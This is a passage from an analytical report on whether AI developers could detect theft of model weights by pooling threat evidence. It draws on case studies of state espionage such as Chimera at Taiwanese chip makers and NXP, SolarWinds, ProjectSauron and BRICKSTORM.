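If each observer sees a different part of the same activity, pooling their evidence ought to help. The COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition let researchers test this on a large scale. Volunteers founded it in March 2020 to share evidence of attacks that exploited the pandemic, and within three months it had more than 4,000 members. It published a list of malicious domains that anyone could use for free. For *Helping hands* (2022), Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues joined the coalition, recorded what its members submitted and tracked what happened to the listed domains.

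The coalition admitted 738 people to its main group for submitting indicators, but only 47 submitted any, and ten of those made 90 percent of the contributions. Most of the domains on the published list came from security companies. A group of five AI developers therefore need not be at a disadvantage because it is small, as long as each of them contributes.

The coalition's checks caused a more serious problem. To avoid listing harmless sites, the coalition looked up each domain on VirusTotal, a service that combines results from dozens of security products. It automatically listed a domain if at least ten products flagged it as malicious and dropped it if fewer than four did. Volunteers were supposed to review domains flagged by four to nine products. Only about 5 percent of the domains that members submitted through the main group reached the list.

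A rule like this removes the evidence that would be most useful against a tailored operation. A server that a state has set up for one victim won't have a bad reputation with even one security product, let alone ten. AI developers would need to share suspicious traces that nobody else had confirmed and accept that many would turn out to be harmless. The theory section's arithmetic suggests that this would be workable, since five companies produce far fewer misleading matches than a hundred.

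The coalition's list added more for domains related to the pandemic, its intended subject, than for others. Browsers, domain registries or other defenders had already acted against 25.1 percent of the pandemic-related domains before they were listed, compared with 58.4 percent of all domains on the list. About three-quarters of the pandemic-related entries therefore gave defenders a chance to act earlier than they otherwise would have. But Bouwman and colleagues estimate that only 1.4 to 3.6 percent of the list was related to the pandemic. Most of the effort had gone into general phishing and other abuse for which defences already existed.

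Smaller groups sometimes do better than paid vendors. The 2020 comparison of vendors included interviews with 14 security professionals in the Netherlands and Japan. A team leader at an oil and gas company said that companies in its sector often shared information before its vendors did. Another, at a bank, described asking four vendors about an advanced actor that had attacked the bank. One vendor had no information, and the other three each had a theory. The bank knew from its own records that one of the theories was wrong.

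The interviews also revealed a reason customers might not demand better coverage. Most of the professionals judged a feed by how much of their analysts' time it wasted on false alarms, and worried much less about attacks it missed. This is sensible for a bank that receives thousands of alerts, but a company that fears one very damaging theft should weigh the two errors differently. If model weights are at stake, missing an intrusion could do far more harm than spending a week on a false lead.

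### Linking incidents by rare traits

Investigators who find no identical indicator can still compare the general patterns of two incidents. Berninger (2019) describes how FireEye, then Mandiant's owner, automated this comparison for its thousands of unattributed activity clusters. The method, which comes from text search, treats each cluster as a document and its traits as words, and gives rare traits more weight than common ones.

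In the standard version, the weight of a trait is

*w* = *f* × ln(*N* / *n*)

where *f* is how often the trait occurs in the cluster, *N* is the number of clusters in the collection and *n* is the number that have the trait. If *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* are the weights of trait *i* in clusters A and B, the similarity of the two clusters is

Σ*aᵢbᵢ* / (√Σ*aᵢ*² × √Σ*bᵢ*²)

The score is 0 if the clusters share no traits and 1 if their traits occur in the same proportions. Analysts can then examine the highest-scoring pairs and decide whether to merge them.

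This example illustrates the effect of rarity. Suppose the collection contains 807 groups, the number in Saha and colleagues' combined database. Two clusters share one trait, and each also has a server that nobody else has used. Each trait occurs once in each cluster that has it. The counts for ShadowPad and Mimikatz below come from the same database, and the other two are assumptions.

| Shared trait | Groups with the trait | Weight | Similarity of the two clusters |
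|---|---|---|---|
| A custom program | 2 | 6.0 | 0.45 |
| ShadowPad | 7 | 4.7 | 0.33 |
| Mimikatz | 46 | 2.9 | 0.15 |
| Logging in with stolen passwords | 400 | 0.7 | 0.01 |

The custom program produces a score about forty times as high as the stolen passwords do. If an actor used a new program and a new server against each victim, only common habits would connect the two clusters. Their score would be about 0.01 even though the same actor was behind both, so no analyst would look at the pair.

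These scores measure resemblance, not the probability that one actor did both. ShadowPad scores nearly three-quarters as high as the custom program, although seven groups are known to use it. The formula treats it as rare because 800 other groups do not have it.

The count of groups also depends on which vendor is counting. Since the two vendors in the 2020 comparison had so few indicators in common, a program that one vendor has seen in only two clusters might appear in many of the other's. The first vendor's analysts would then give the program too much weight. Pooling data would correct some of these errors and produce new matches.

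A trait can also become common suddenly. Bilge and Dumitras found that the volume of attacks using a zero-day grew by up to 100,000 times after the flaw became public, probably because many other attackers had copied a proven exploit. Two break-ins that used the same flaw before disclosure may well be the work of the same attacker, but if one of them happened a month after disclosure, the shared flaw is very weak evidence of a link. Investigators therefore need the date of each intrusion as well as its traits.

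### Tools that different Chinese groups share

Chinese espionage groups have shared tools for more than a decade. In its 2013 report *Supply Chain Analysis*, FireEye examined 11 campaigns that had at first seemed unrelated and found that they shared malware and pieces of code. Some of their programs had the same timestamps, and some had the same digital certificates, which attackers use to make a program appear to come from a legitimate company.

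Traits like these would score highly under Berninger's method, and an analyst might conclude that one group had run all 11 campaigns. FireEye thought it more likely that a common supplier, which it called a digital quartermaster, had built tools for several groups. The evidence did not rule out a single large organisation or informal exchange between groups. All three arrangements would leave much the same traces in a victim's network.

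A later example is ShadowPad, a backdoor program that lets an intruder return to a computer and control it. In a 2021 study for the security company SentinelOne, Hsieh and Chen concluded that ShadowPad's developer probably sold it privately to a limited set of customers. They also observed that some groups stopped developing their own backdoors once they had access to ShadowPad. Buying a good tool was cheaper for these groups than maintaining one, and it also made them harder to tell apart.

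When attacker groups share a tool, finding it at two AI developers is weaker evidence that one actor attacked both, but it can still help the developers find intruders. If one company finds ShadowPad on a server and a second company then searches for it and finds it too, the second has discovered a break-in, whichever group was responsible. Sharing makes such discoveries more likely, because a defender who learns to recognise the tool can detect every group that uses it. Not knowing which group was responsible matters more afterwards, when the companies try to work out what the intruder wanted and whether weights were the target.

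A common supplier could also undermine a state's efforts to keep its operations separate. Two teams might use different servers and break in by different routes, yet receive programs from the same developer containing the same unusual code. That code would then link operations the teams had planned independently. A state aware of this risk can pay for separate development, but it would lose much of the saving that makes a common supplier attractive.

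### Who found the intruder, and how long it took

Records of real investigations measure how often a victim learns of a break-in from somebody else, which is closer to the practical question. In Mandiant's cases, the share of break-ins first reported by outsiders fell from 43 percent in 2024 to 34 percent in 2025, as victims discovered more of them themselves. The median time before discovery nevertheless rose by three days.

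Ransomware affects these totals because an attacker who wants a ransom has to announce the attack. In ransomware cases, the attacker was the first to tell the victim 44 percent of the time, and an outsider was first 15 percent of the time. Ransomware made up 13 percent of investigations, so outsiders were the first to tell the victim in about 37 percent of the rest. That figure is a better comparison for espionage, though it still includes many cases with other motives.

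Even 37 percent is an upper estimate of what cross-victim correlation contributes, because only some outside reports begin with another victim's evidence. A report may come from police who have seized a server, a customer who has received a strange email or a researcher who has found stolen data for sale. Outside reports also tend to come later. The median time to discovery was 25 days for intrusions that outsiders reported, compared with nine days for those that victims found themselves.

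A company's own staff usually catch the careless intruders first, which leaves the more careful ones for outsiders to find, so the difference does not prove that outsiders are slow. Without the outside reports, many of those intrusions would have lasted longer than 25 days. If a company's own staff have noticed nothing, a late warning from outside may be the only one it gets.

Kutscher wrote that the figures rest on more than 500,000 hours of investigations, but even a large sample can be biased. This one leaves out undiscovered intrusions and covers only victims that hired Mandiant, and a company with a strong security team may investigate on its own. A single large campaign can also change a year's figures if Mandiant handles many of the victims.

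Leaving out intrusions that are never discovered makes the typical time to discovery look much shorter. Suppose that 40 percent of all espionage intrusions are never discovered, and that the rest have the 122-day median of Mandiant's espionage cases, with the same chance of discovery every day. It would then take about 315 days for half of all intrusions to be discovered. If more than half are never discovered, the full set of intrusions has no median time to discovery.

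The sample is also a poor guide to how useful outside warnings would be to AI developers, because most organisations in it probably share software, suppliers and attackers with thousands of others. If a state attacked a developer with tools it didn't use on other targets, the 34 percent of cases in which an outsider detected the attack first would be an optimistic estimate of the developer's chance of being warned.

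## Case reports: state theft from small groups of high-value companies

Mandiant's figures cover many industries and include attacks by both spies and criminals. A few past campaigns are closer to the situation of AI developers, because a state wanted something that only a few companies had. The targets were chip designs, jet-engine technology and Covid-19 vaccine research.

### Chip makers in Taiwan

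In 2018 and 2019, hackers broke into several chip companies at the Hsinchu Science Park in Taiwan. CyCraft, a Taiwanese security company, investigated and concluded that a single group, which it named Chimera, was responsible. *Operation Chimera*, by Chen, Lin and Jiang, describes three of the victims, calling them companies A, B and C.

Company A was already paying CyCraft to monitor its computers. CyCraft found malicious activity on 9 and 10 December 2019, by which time the intruder had compromised 15 computers and six accounts. Company B had no such arrangement, and the intruder had been in its network for more than a year, returning about once a quarter to collect new files. The contrast is a good argument for monitoring, but CyCraft has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells monitoring. An intruder with a valid password could also have visited company A earlier without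 leaving a program behind.

CyCraft gave two accounts of how the break-in at company B was discovered. According to its *Chimera APT Threat Report*, staff at company B noticed suspicious activity while upgrading their network. According to the later presentation, company C noticed strange activity coming from B after the two companies had connected their networks for a joint project. Both could be true if the upgrade was the work of connecting the two networks. The accounts also differ on the number of compromised computers (24 or 14) and on when the attack began (October or August 2018). If company C noticed first, it needed no indicators from anyone else, because it could see the intruder's activity on its own connection to B.

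The group reused its main backdoor, a version of Cobalt Strike disguised as Google's software updater. Cobalt Strike is a commercial program for testing defences, but attackers often misuse it. Chen and colleagues found the identical file at three or more companies. On the day CyCraft discovered it at company A, VirusTotal had no record of it, so a defender who relied on the file's public reputation would have found nothing wrong. CyCraft could match the files because it had searched inside several companies in the same industry.

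The group also packed stolen files with a copy of the archiving program WinRAR that differed from the original by one byte, and locked them with a password that insulted Google. Its servers varied more, and it rented them from Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, where traffic looks ordinary. One server name from company B and one from the backdoor shared by several companies both began with "chrome-applat" but had different endings. A search for either exact name would have missed the connection, but an analyst who saw both would probably have noticed it.

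After publishing its report, CyCraft learned from feedback that the same group had attacked more than seven chip companies. Publishing the evidence therefore helped identify more victims in a small industry, the result AI developers would hope for. The number of successful break-ins is less certain because the presentation describes the seven as targeted in some places, and as attacked or compromised in others.

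Investigators could also list some of the files the group took from company B, because the intruder's archiving commands contained the file names. These files included product roadmaps, chip settings and guides to software development kits. CyCraft suspected a China-based group, partly because the methods resembled those in earlier attacks. The presentation added that the intruders used simplified Chinese and kept regular working hours in the UTC+8 time zone, although Taiwan is in that zone too.

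### How an airline led investigators to NXP

The same group had already broken into NXP, a large Dutch chip maker, as the Dutch newspaper NRC revealed in November 2023. According to Techzine's summary of NRC's findings, *What made NXP so valuable to Chinese hackers?*, the hackers got in around October 2017 with login details from breaches at other services. They evaded two-step verification by changing the phone numbers on accounts, and returned every few weeks until early 2020 without NXP noticing.

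According to NRC, the intrusion at NXP surfaced because of a break-in at the airline Transavia. Official records support the timing. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch SA fines Transavia for poor personal data security*, which republishes a decision by the Dutch privacy regulator, reports that a hacker entered Transavia's systems in September 2019 through two accounts in its IT department. The password was easy to guess, and the accounts needed no second form of identification. Transavia told the regulator in October, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *Transavia fined for poor security of passenger personal data* (2021), and closed the security hole at the end of November, according to the Dutch trade publication Computable. NXP told investors that it became aware of a compromise of some of its systems in January 2020, about three months after Transavia's notification.

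The link between the two events depends on NRC's reporting. The regulator's summary did not name the attacker, and NXP did not tell investors how it had learned of the intrusion. Accounts of the technical evidence also differ. Computable reported that Fox-IT, the security firm investigating at Transavia, saw the airline's attackers connecting to IP addresses in Eindhoven. *Chinese hackers siphoned data from NXP's network for two years* (van Gerven) described connections coming from NXP's addresses.

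The direction of the traffic affects how strong the lead was. If the attackers reached Transavia from NXP's addresses, they were probably going through NXP's network, which would be nearly direct evidence that they controlled machines there. Traffic towards Eindhoven would be more ambiguous, and Fox-IT would have had to find out who was at the other end and why. In both versions, the attackers' own traffic linked the two operations, and an outside firm noticed it. NXP then hired Fox-IT as well, so the same investigators could compare the two networks.

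Transavia, an airline, held passenger data rather than chip designs, and its defences were poor. If chip makers had shared evidence only with each other, they would have left out the company whose break-in led to the discovery of the one at NXP. In the theory section's terms, Transavia was an additional victim with a high chance of noticing the intruders, and their carelessness there ended more than two years of successful concealment at NXP.

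### Connecting Europe to Taiwan

Fox-IT and its parent company, NCC Group, published their findings in January 2021, referring to a European semiconductor company without naming NXP. In an interview for Duo's *Attackers Eyeing Cloud Platforms*, Christo Butcher, Fox-IT's head of threat intelligence, said the victims included the chip company and some airlines. The attackers had spent up to three years inside a single network.

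CyCraft's *Threat Attribution* compared these European cases with CyCraft's own. The two sets of attacks shared 42 of the 67 techniques used and three file hashes, but no domain names. CyCraft concluded with high confidence that Chimera was responsible for both.

The number of shared techniques is weaker evidence than it looks, because some are common, such as logging in with valid accounts and scheduling tasks on other machines. Two of the three matching files were also weak evidence because, as CyCraft acknowledged, other attackers could easily use them. One was the altered copy of WinRAR, which somebody had uploaded to VirusTotal in 2009.

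The third file, a program for sending stolen data to Google Drive, Dropbox or OneDrive, was much more distinctive. Chen and colleagues had described the same program in their account of company C. This makes a common author likely, although CyCraft warned that Chinese groups share tools and possibly staff. MITRE ATT&CK's *Chimera* (2020) also attributes the attacks to one group, but it draws on the same investigations, so it adds little independent support.

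This comparison came a year after NXP had learned of its intrusion, too late to help find it. An earlier comparison might have worked, because the group was active in Taiwan and at NXP at the same time for more than a year. If the program for uploading stolen data was on NXP's servers, a hash from Taiwan could have exposed the intrusion. CyCraft did not separate the European victims in its comparison, so it is unclear which of them had the file.

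NXP's loss is also unclear. In February 2020 the company was still evaluating the amount and type of data involved. A year later it told investors that the compromise had caused no material damage, but did not say what the intruders had copied. Fox-IT's experts concluded that the hackers had taken intellectual property over a long period, and NXP has confirmed that they took some. Techzine could not determine exactly what they took, though NXP may know more than it has disclosed.

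The two companies also differed in what they made public. Transavia disclosed its breach at the time and informed the affected passengers. NXP mentioned its breach briefly in its annual reports and privately warned suppliers, including ASML, which makes chip-manufacturing machines. Privacy law requires companies to report many losses of personal data, but an AI developer whose model weights were stolen might have no similar duty to tell other developers, because weights are not a customer database.

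### Jet engines and the Jiangsu officers

In October 2018 US prosecutors charged two officers of the Jiangsu branch of China's Ministry of State Security over the aerospace campaign, along with hackers and company insiders who worked for them. *Justice Department Charges Chinese Intelligence Officers and Recruits in Commercial Hacking Conspiracy* (Kahn, 2018) reports ten defendants and two conspiracies. According to *Chinese Intelligence Officers and Their Recruited Hackers and Insiders Conspired to Steal* (Department of Justice, 2018), the intrusions lasted more than five years, and a main aim was to get information about a turbofan engine for airliners.

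The Hill's *Chinese intel officers charged with hacking US companies* reported that the hackers targeted more than a dozen companies. Not all of them made engines. Radio Free Asia's *Chinese Hackers, Agents in Plot to Hack Aerospace Tech From US Companies* reported that the hackers also targeted companies in Arizona, Massachusetts and Oregon that were linked to the engine project. A Chinese state-owned company was developing a comparable engine at the time.

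The hackers sent deceptive emails, hijacked domains and planted malware on websites that employees of other target companies were likely to visit. Dark Reading's *DOJ Charges 10 Chinese Nationals in Elaborate Cyberespionage Case* describes these methods and dates the campaign from January 2010 to May 2015. It also names one of the programs they used, Sakula, which gives an attacker remote control of a computer and had been in circulation since at least 2012. Using one victim's website to infect the next leaves evidence that directly links the two, much like the connection between NXP and Transavia.

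One target was a French aerospace manufacturer with an office in Suzhou, in Jiangsu province. Prosecutors alleged that in January 2014 an employee there infected a company computer with malware supplied by an intelligence officer. A month later, foreign law enforcement alerted the company. The Suzhou office's head of IT and security, allegedly another recruit, told the officers about the alert, and they arranged for the deletion of a domain that linked them to the malware. Radio Free Asia reported that the warning helped the ministry hide its involvement to some extent.

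The police found the intrusion and told the victim, which tipped off the attacker. AI developers that share evidence would face the same risk. If a developer suspects an insider of working for a state, an indicator sent to its general security team may reach the suspect. Sending it only to a few trusted people reduces that risk but leaves fewer staff to search for a match.

Some of the reuse served no operational purpose. One of the hackers allegedly gave a friend malware from the state campaign, and the friend used it against a technology company in San Diego for private gain. Prosecutors charged this as the second conspiracy. Even if a state plans a separate set of tools for every target, its contractors may use them elsewhere.

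The October charges were the third set since September against Jiangsu officers and people working for them. One earlier case concerned Xu Yanjun, an officer who approached aviation experts under false names. In 2017 an engineer at GE Aviation, a US engine maker, accepted an invitation to give a talk in China. The FBI learned of the contact and worked with GE to keep Xu talking, and Belgian police arrested him in April 2018. A US jury convicted him in 2021, and evidence at his trial also connected him to the malware at the French manufacturer.

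Investigators could see that connection because they had the officer's own communications. Neither company could have worked it out from its network logs. The evidence in Xu's case was tested at trial, whereas the charges against the ten defendants are still allegations. The public documents describe what the ministry wanted in more detail than what it got, and they do not list the files stolen from each company.

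### Covid-19 vaccine research

Covid-19 vaccine developers were another small group of valuable targets. On 16 July 2020 British, American and Canadian security agencies published a joint advisory about APT29, a hacking group that they judged to be almost certainly part of Russia's intelligence services. APT29 had attacked organisations developing vaccines in all three countries, and the agencies thought it was highly likely that the group wanted to steal research.

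APT29 used two custom programs, WellMess and WellMail, against these organisations. Security researchers had described WellMess in 2018 but had not publicly connected it to APT29. The agencies made that connection and published indicators that any laboratory could search for in its own systems. They did not publish the number of victims or what the group had stolen, so outsiders could not tell how many attempts had succeeded.

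Four months later Microsoft reported attacks by one Russian and two North Korean state groups on seven prominent companies researching vaccines and treatments. The companies were in Canada, France, India, South Korea and the United States. The Russian group tried large numbers of passwords, one North Korean group posed as recruiters, and the other sent emails under the World Health Organization's name. Microsoft's security products blocked most of the attempts. Microsoft notified all the targets and offered help where an attack had succeeded.

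Microsoft could see the attacks on seven vaccine companies together because the companies used its services. It could recognise the attackers' common interest from the list of targets, even if the groups shared no tools. But that interest wasn't enough to show that the attacks were one campaign. They happened in the same few months, but two countries were behind them.

The best-known loss of vaccine documents was at a regulator, the European Medicines Agency, which disclosed a cyberattack in December 2020. Pfizer and BioNTech announced that the intruders had accessed documents about their vaccine on the agency's server. They knew of no breach of their own systems in connection with the attack. They learned of the loss because the agency had noticed the break-in and told them, and better monitoring of their own networks would not have revealed it.

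### The cases compared

| Case | Known victims | What the attackers reused | Who noticed first | How other victims came to light | Duration | What is known about the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers in Taiwan | More than seven companies | Backdoor, archiving program, password | CyCraft at company A; company B or C at B | CyCraft's investigations, then feedback on its report | Over a year at B; two days of known activity at A | Names of some stolen files |
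| NXP and the airlines | One chip maker, Transavia and other airlines | Network connections, program for uploading stolen data | Transavia or its investigators | Fox-IT followed connections between Transavia's attackers and NXP | Over two years at NXP | Intellectual property, not publicly specified |
| Jet engines | Over a dozen companies | Malware, victims' websites, intelligence officers | Foreign law enforcement, in the French case | Criminal investigations | Over five years | Engine information sought; no public inventory |
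| Vaccines: APT29 | Number not published | WellMess and WellMail | Not published | Joint government advisory | Months in 2020 | Not published |
| Vaccines: Microsoft's report | Seven companies, three state groups | No link between the groups needed | Microsoft, for the set as a whole | Microsoft notified each target | Months in 2020 | Most attempts blocked; thefts not published |

The view across companies nearly always came from a security firm, the police, an intelligence agency or a platform that worked across several organisations. The main possible exception is company C's warning about company B, but C was a business partner whose network was connected to B's. None of the cases includes a confirmed example of a company finding a spy through an indicator from a direct competitor. The feedback from Taiwan may include such examples, but it came after CyCraft had published.

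Five AI developers that exchanged indicators only among themselves would be relying on the kind of link that these cases support least. They would do better to include a security firm or government agency that also sees attacks on their suppliers and on unrelated organisations, such as airlines.

### How similar AI developers are

Like frontier AI developers today, a few companies in each of these industries had knowledge that would have taken a state years and a great deal of money to develop. Chip makers and engine makers also share suppliers and specialist staff, and an intelligence officer who wanted engine technology could look for useful people at several companies. AI researchers likewise move between a few employers, so one researcher may be worth approaching for knowledge of more than one company.

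The attackers in these cases also targeted companies beyond the few that held the main secret. Chen and colleagues described attacks on chip makers' subsidiaries, partners and competitors, and the engine campaign reached parts suppliers. More recently, Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state-sponsored cyberattacks target Taiwan semiconductor industry* described a China-linked group that sent deceptive emails to a chemical company important to chip production. Attempts to steal from a few AI developers could therefore affect many other companies.

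Stealing model weights can take fewer visits than stealing chip or engine designs. Those designs are spread over thousands of documents, so a thief has to search for them and keep coming back as engineers write new ones. With model weights, one complete copy is enough. If Chimera visited NXP every three weeks for 27 months, it made about 39 visits. With a 1 percent chance of discovery on each visit, the chance of being discovered at least once would be 32 percent. A thief who visited an AI developer only to copy a new model four times a year would make nine visits in the same period, which would lower that chance to 9 percent.

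The size of the weight files, however, would make theft easier to detect, because each of those nine visits would require moving far more data. At company B, Chimera split its archives into 71-megabyte pieces. Two terabytes of weights would fill about 28,000 of them. Most chip companies would have had no reason to notice a few extra uploads to OneDrive, but thousands from a server that stores weights should be conspicuous if anyone is monitoring it. The compression that Brown and colleagues studied would reduce this advantage for defenders but not remove it.

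Half of a chip company's documents could still be very useful to a competitor, but a model usually would not run with half of its weight files missing. A developer that interrupts a copy may therefore prevent most of the harm. NXP's investigators also had many documents to account for, while a developer mainly needs to establish whether a complete copy was taken. Good access logs could show this faster than investigators could inventory stolen designs.

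Cloud hosting complicates the comparison with AI developers. Chimera hid its servers and uploads among ordinary traffic to large cloud services. AI developers move huge amounts of data within and between data centres every day, so a thief who stays on the same provider's network has even more traffic to hide in. But the provider may have records of that traffic that the intruder cannot delete, and it may serve several developers. It could then spot attacks across several companies, as Microsoft did during the vaccine attacks, if its contracts and its customers' need to protect trade secrets allow it to examine the records.

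AI developers also have more money for security than an airline or most of the suppliers in these cases, and their own models can help search logs. A frontier developer should not have an IT account with a guessable password and no two-factor authentication. Each developer is therefore probably more likely to notice an intruder than NXP was. Other victims are also less likely to learn of a campaign because one developer had weak security. They would more probably learn of it through a contractor or an unrelated organisation, as happened with Transavia.

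### The campaigns nobody found

All these cases are known because something went wrong for the attacker or because someone had an unusually wide view, so campaigns in which neither was true are missing. The sample therefore overstates how often state hackers reuse tools, since reuse is one of the main ways investigators connect victims.

To illustrate the size of this bias, suppose that half of all state campaigns against small groups of companies reuse tools and half use tailored ones. If investigators connect the victims in 60 percent of the campaigns that reuse tools and 5 percent of the tailored ones, 92 percent of the campaigns they connect would involve reuse. Chimera, the Jiangsu officers and APT29 all reused tools. Under these assumptions, there is a 79 percent chance that three connected campaigns would all involve reuse. The chance would still be 42 percent if four-fifths of all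 campaigns were tailored. The three cases are therefore weak evidence of how common tailored operations are.

An AI developer looking for precedents will miss cases that investigators solved but kept confidential, as well as those nobody discovered. NXP knew about its intrusion in January 2020, and Fox-IT described it a year later without naming the company, but nobody publicly connected NXP to Transavia until NRC did in November 2023. Without that reporting, the public would still know of NXP's intrusion only from a few sentences about an unidentified attacker in its annual reports. Other companies' annual reports may contain similar sentences.

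The sample also leaves out some successes for defenders. A company that catches an intruder and shuts them out on the first day may never learn that it was one of several targets, and has little reason to publish anything. Long intrusions like the one at NXP attract reporters, so the intrusions in these cases probably lasted longer than those that companies stopped by themselves.

Investigators can lose track of what a group is doing even when they know its methods well. By January 2021 Fox-IT had examined and published the tools and methods Chimera used against several victims. Butcher believed the group was still active but did not know what it was working on.

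## Case reports: espionage tailored to each victim

Chimera used the same backdoor at several chip companies, which let CyCraft connect the intrusions. The attackers in three other espionage operations tried much harder to avoid leaving the same traces at different victims. Investigators still found links, but some of those links depended on how many organisations the attackers had entered.

### ProjectSauron

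In September 2015 a security product from the Russian company Kaspersky flagged unusual traffic in a customer's network. Kaspersky's *ProjectSauron* (2016) traced the discovery of an espionage operation to that one alert. Kaspersky's researchers found a strange program in the memory of a domain controller, the server that checks passwords for a Windows network. The program was disguised as a component for approving new passwords, so it received passwords in readable form whenever anyone logged in or changed a password.

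Kaspersky then searched telemetry from its other customers and found more than 30 infected organisations in Russia, Iran, Rwanda and possibly Italian-speaking countries. The victims included government bodies, military organisations and research centres. The attackers had been active since at least June 2011, more than four years before the alert, and the public learned of them only in August 2016.

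The attackers built almost every main program separately for its target, with its own file name, size and timestamp, and gave each victim its own servers. A hash or domain from one victim would therefore have been almost useless to another. Kaspersky collected 28 domains on 11 IP addresses that might have belonged to the operation. If no two victims shared an address, Kaspersky had found the servers for at most 11 of the 30 or more organisations.

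But the attackers had repackaged one platform for each victim rather than writing new software. Much of the platform ran on a modified version of Lua, a scripting language that rarely appears in malware. Kaspersky considered some similarities in code structure inevitable and published YARA rules, which are search patterns for pieces of code or text inside files. These rules can match programs whose names, sizes and hashes all differ.

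The American security company Symantec found the same attackers through one of its own customers. Symantec's *Strider* reports that the company's behavioural engine, which looks for suspicious actions, flagged a program that the customer then submitted for analysis. Symantec found infections on 36 computers in seven organisations, including an airline in China and an embassy in Belgium. Russia is the only country on both companies' lists, so each company had probably found victims that the other had missed. Symantec also found that the attackers stored different modules in the same file format and encrypted them with one repeating key, which investigators can search for even if the rest of the file changes.

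The choice of targets also linked the cases. Many of the organisations used the same uncommon program to encrypt network traffic, and the attackers looked for its keys and servers. An investigator who noticed this after the first few cases could have used the program's customer list to identify likely victims.

Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, then a Kaspersky researcher, told SC Media that even these attackers had to rely on the victim's computers to stay in place and on its network to send data out. Both activities leave anomalies that a good detection system can flag without evidence from anyone else. Kaspersky also listed large data transfers among the mistakes that had exposed earlier groups, and a thief copying model weights over a network could hardly avoid such a transfer.

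### SolarWinds

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program for managing computer networks. Attackers broke into the company in 2019 and put a backdoor into Orion's updates, which customers installed from late March 2020. My TechDecisions reported that up to 18,000 networks were affected. According to SecurityWeek, the attackers, who some believe were sponsored by Russia, used more malware against only a few hundred victims that interested them.

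The attackers used different tools on each machine in those networks. Microsoft (2021) found that the loaders, small programs that start a copy of Cobalt Strike in a computer's memory, had different file names, folders and timestamps. Most copies of Cobalt Strike contacted a different domain, and the attackers also varied the passwords on their archives of stolen files. Microsoft concluded that they wanted to stop victims from finding all their compromised machines and from usefully sharing evidence with each other.

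They also hid the connection between the loaders and Orion. The backdoor saved a loader and a script on the computer, then changed a Windows setting so that the script would run the next time a routine Windows program started. The script launched the loader and undid the change. A defender who found the loader would see no sign that Orion had put it there, so the attackers could still keep the backdoor.

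If each victim had found only a loader, comparing those loaders would probably not have revealed the common route. The security company FireEye exposed that route in December 2020, when it published indicators for the Orion backdoor. FireEye was itself a victim, as Dark Reading's *Microsoft Releases New Info on SolarWinds Attack Chain* notes. Microsoft (2020) directed its customers to the indicators. Every Orion customer could then check whether it had installed a compromised update and whether any of its machines had contacted the backdoor's first domain.

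Microsoft also used that domain to find the tailored tools. Most of the machines it examined had contacted the domain and done little else. In May and June 2020, a handful had connected to other ordinary-looking domains soon afterwards. Microsoft's researchers examined those machines closely and found how the attackers had moved from the backdoor to the loaders. Symantec found one type of loader, Raindrop, on computers that apparently hadn't received it from Orion, but each of their networks had at least one computer with the Orion backdoor. Checking for the backdoor therefore identified the affected networks, even if the loader was on another machine.

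With many loaders to compare, Microsoft found traits the attackers had failed to vary. Many of the loaders contained a function whose name began with "Tk", and all of them had arrived between 08:00 and 17:00 UTC. Each copy of Cobalt Strike had its own identifying number, called a watermark, but every watermark began with a 3 when written in hexadecimal (base 16). A random number would begin with a 3 one time in 16.

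The eight watermarks that Microsoft gave as examples share a rarer pattern. Each is the computer code for four digits, such as 0411, a form that only about one in 430,000 random numbers of the same length would have. The attackers probably used the same tool or habit to create them all. A defender could search for the pattern without knowing any particular watermark.

The attackers did not reach every victim through Orion. Redmondmag's *Microsoft Goes Deep on 'Solorigate' Secondary Attack Methods* (2021) noted that, according to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), they had also used more ordinary ways in. An organisation breached that way would not have found the intrusion by checking Orion. An attacker interested in only five AI developers would also have little reason to put a backdoor into 18,000 networks, since any of their owners might discover it.

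### BRICKSTORM

BRICKSTORM is a backdoor used by a suspected Chinese group, which Google calls UNC5221, and by closely related activity clusters. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes intrusions that Mandiant had investigated since March 2025 at American law firms, software services, and outsourcing and technology companies. The intruders installed BRICKSTORM on network appliances and stayed for 393 days on average.

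That average is a mean, so if the chance of discovery was the same every day, half of these intrusions were discovered within about 272 days and 60 percent within a year. The 60 percent figure is better for defenders than the 47 percent in the theory section, which treated the average as a median, but it still leaves out intrusions that nobody found. Companies typically keep logs for 90 days, according to Google Cloud (2026), and on the same assumption four-fifths of the intrusions lasted longer than that. Mandiant often could not establish how the intruders had got in because the records were gone.

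Mandiant never saw the same BRICKSTORM file or command-and-control domain at two victims. Yoder and colleagues published some file hashes anyway, but warned that searching for those exact files was unlikely to find anything. They recommended searching for behaviour instead. For example, an appliance's management address normally needs to contact only the manufacturer, so any other outside connection deserves investigation.

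The intruders had a more distinctive habit in vCenter, which companies use to manage virtual machines. They copied an important server, such as a domain controller or a password vault, to extract files from it. They never switched the copy on, so its security software never ran, and in one logged example they deleted it within half an hour. An AI developer could look for such copies in its own records without any indicators from other victims.

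YARA rules were the most effective way to find BRICKSTORM itself. One of Mandiant's rules matches a file that contains any eight of about 50 pieces of text, most of them names of functions and source files. Some copies of BRICKSTORM had scrambled names, so another rule matches files that contain long random names together with the code that decrypts the program's text. Yoder and colleagues knew of several customers that had found BRICKSTORM by running such rules over their backups. Backups matter because the intruders sometimes deleted the program from the live system after using it.

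These discoveries show that evidence from one victim can reveal another victim even if the attacker never reuses a file or server. Google's John Hultquist told The Stack that many other organisations that searched would also find the group had been inside their systems for some time.

The attackers also changed the code. CISA's *BRICKSTORM Backdoor* (2025), a joint report with the US National Security Agency and Canada's cyber agency, came out on 4 December, and the agencies added three samples two weeks later. HSToday's *CISA and Partners Release Update to Malware Analysis Report* notes that some of the new samples were written in Rust and that the update included two new YARA rules. The version Mandiant described was in Go, and a rule based on names from that code would be unlikely to match a Rust rewrite.

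The security company Volexity published a similar case in June 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the intruders had been inside the victim for at least 18 months, used few domains and IP addresses per victim, and gave the program a different name on each device. They had also broken into the company that managed the victim's IT, and Volexity believes they reached the victim that way. After the victim removed them, they came back with stolen administrator passwords and installed PLENET, a newer version of the backdoor. Google had reported the same program in February 2026 in attacks by a cluster it tracks under a different name.

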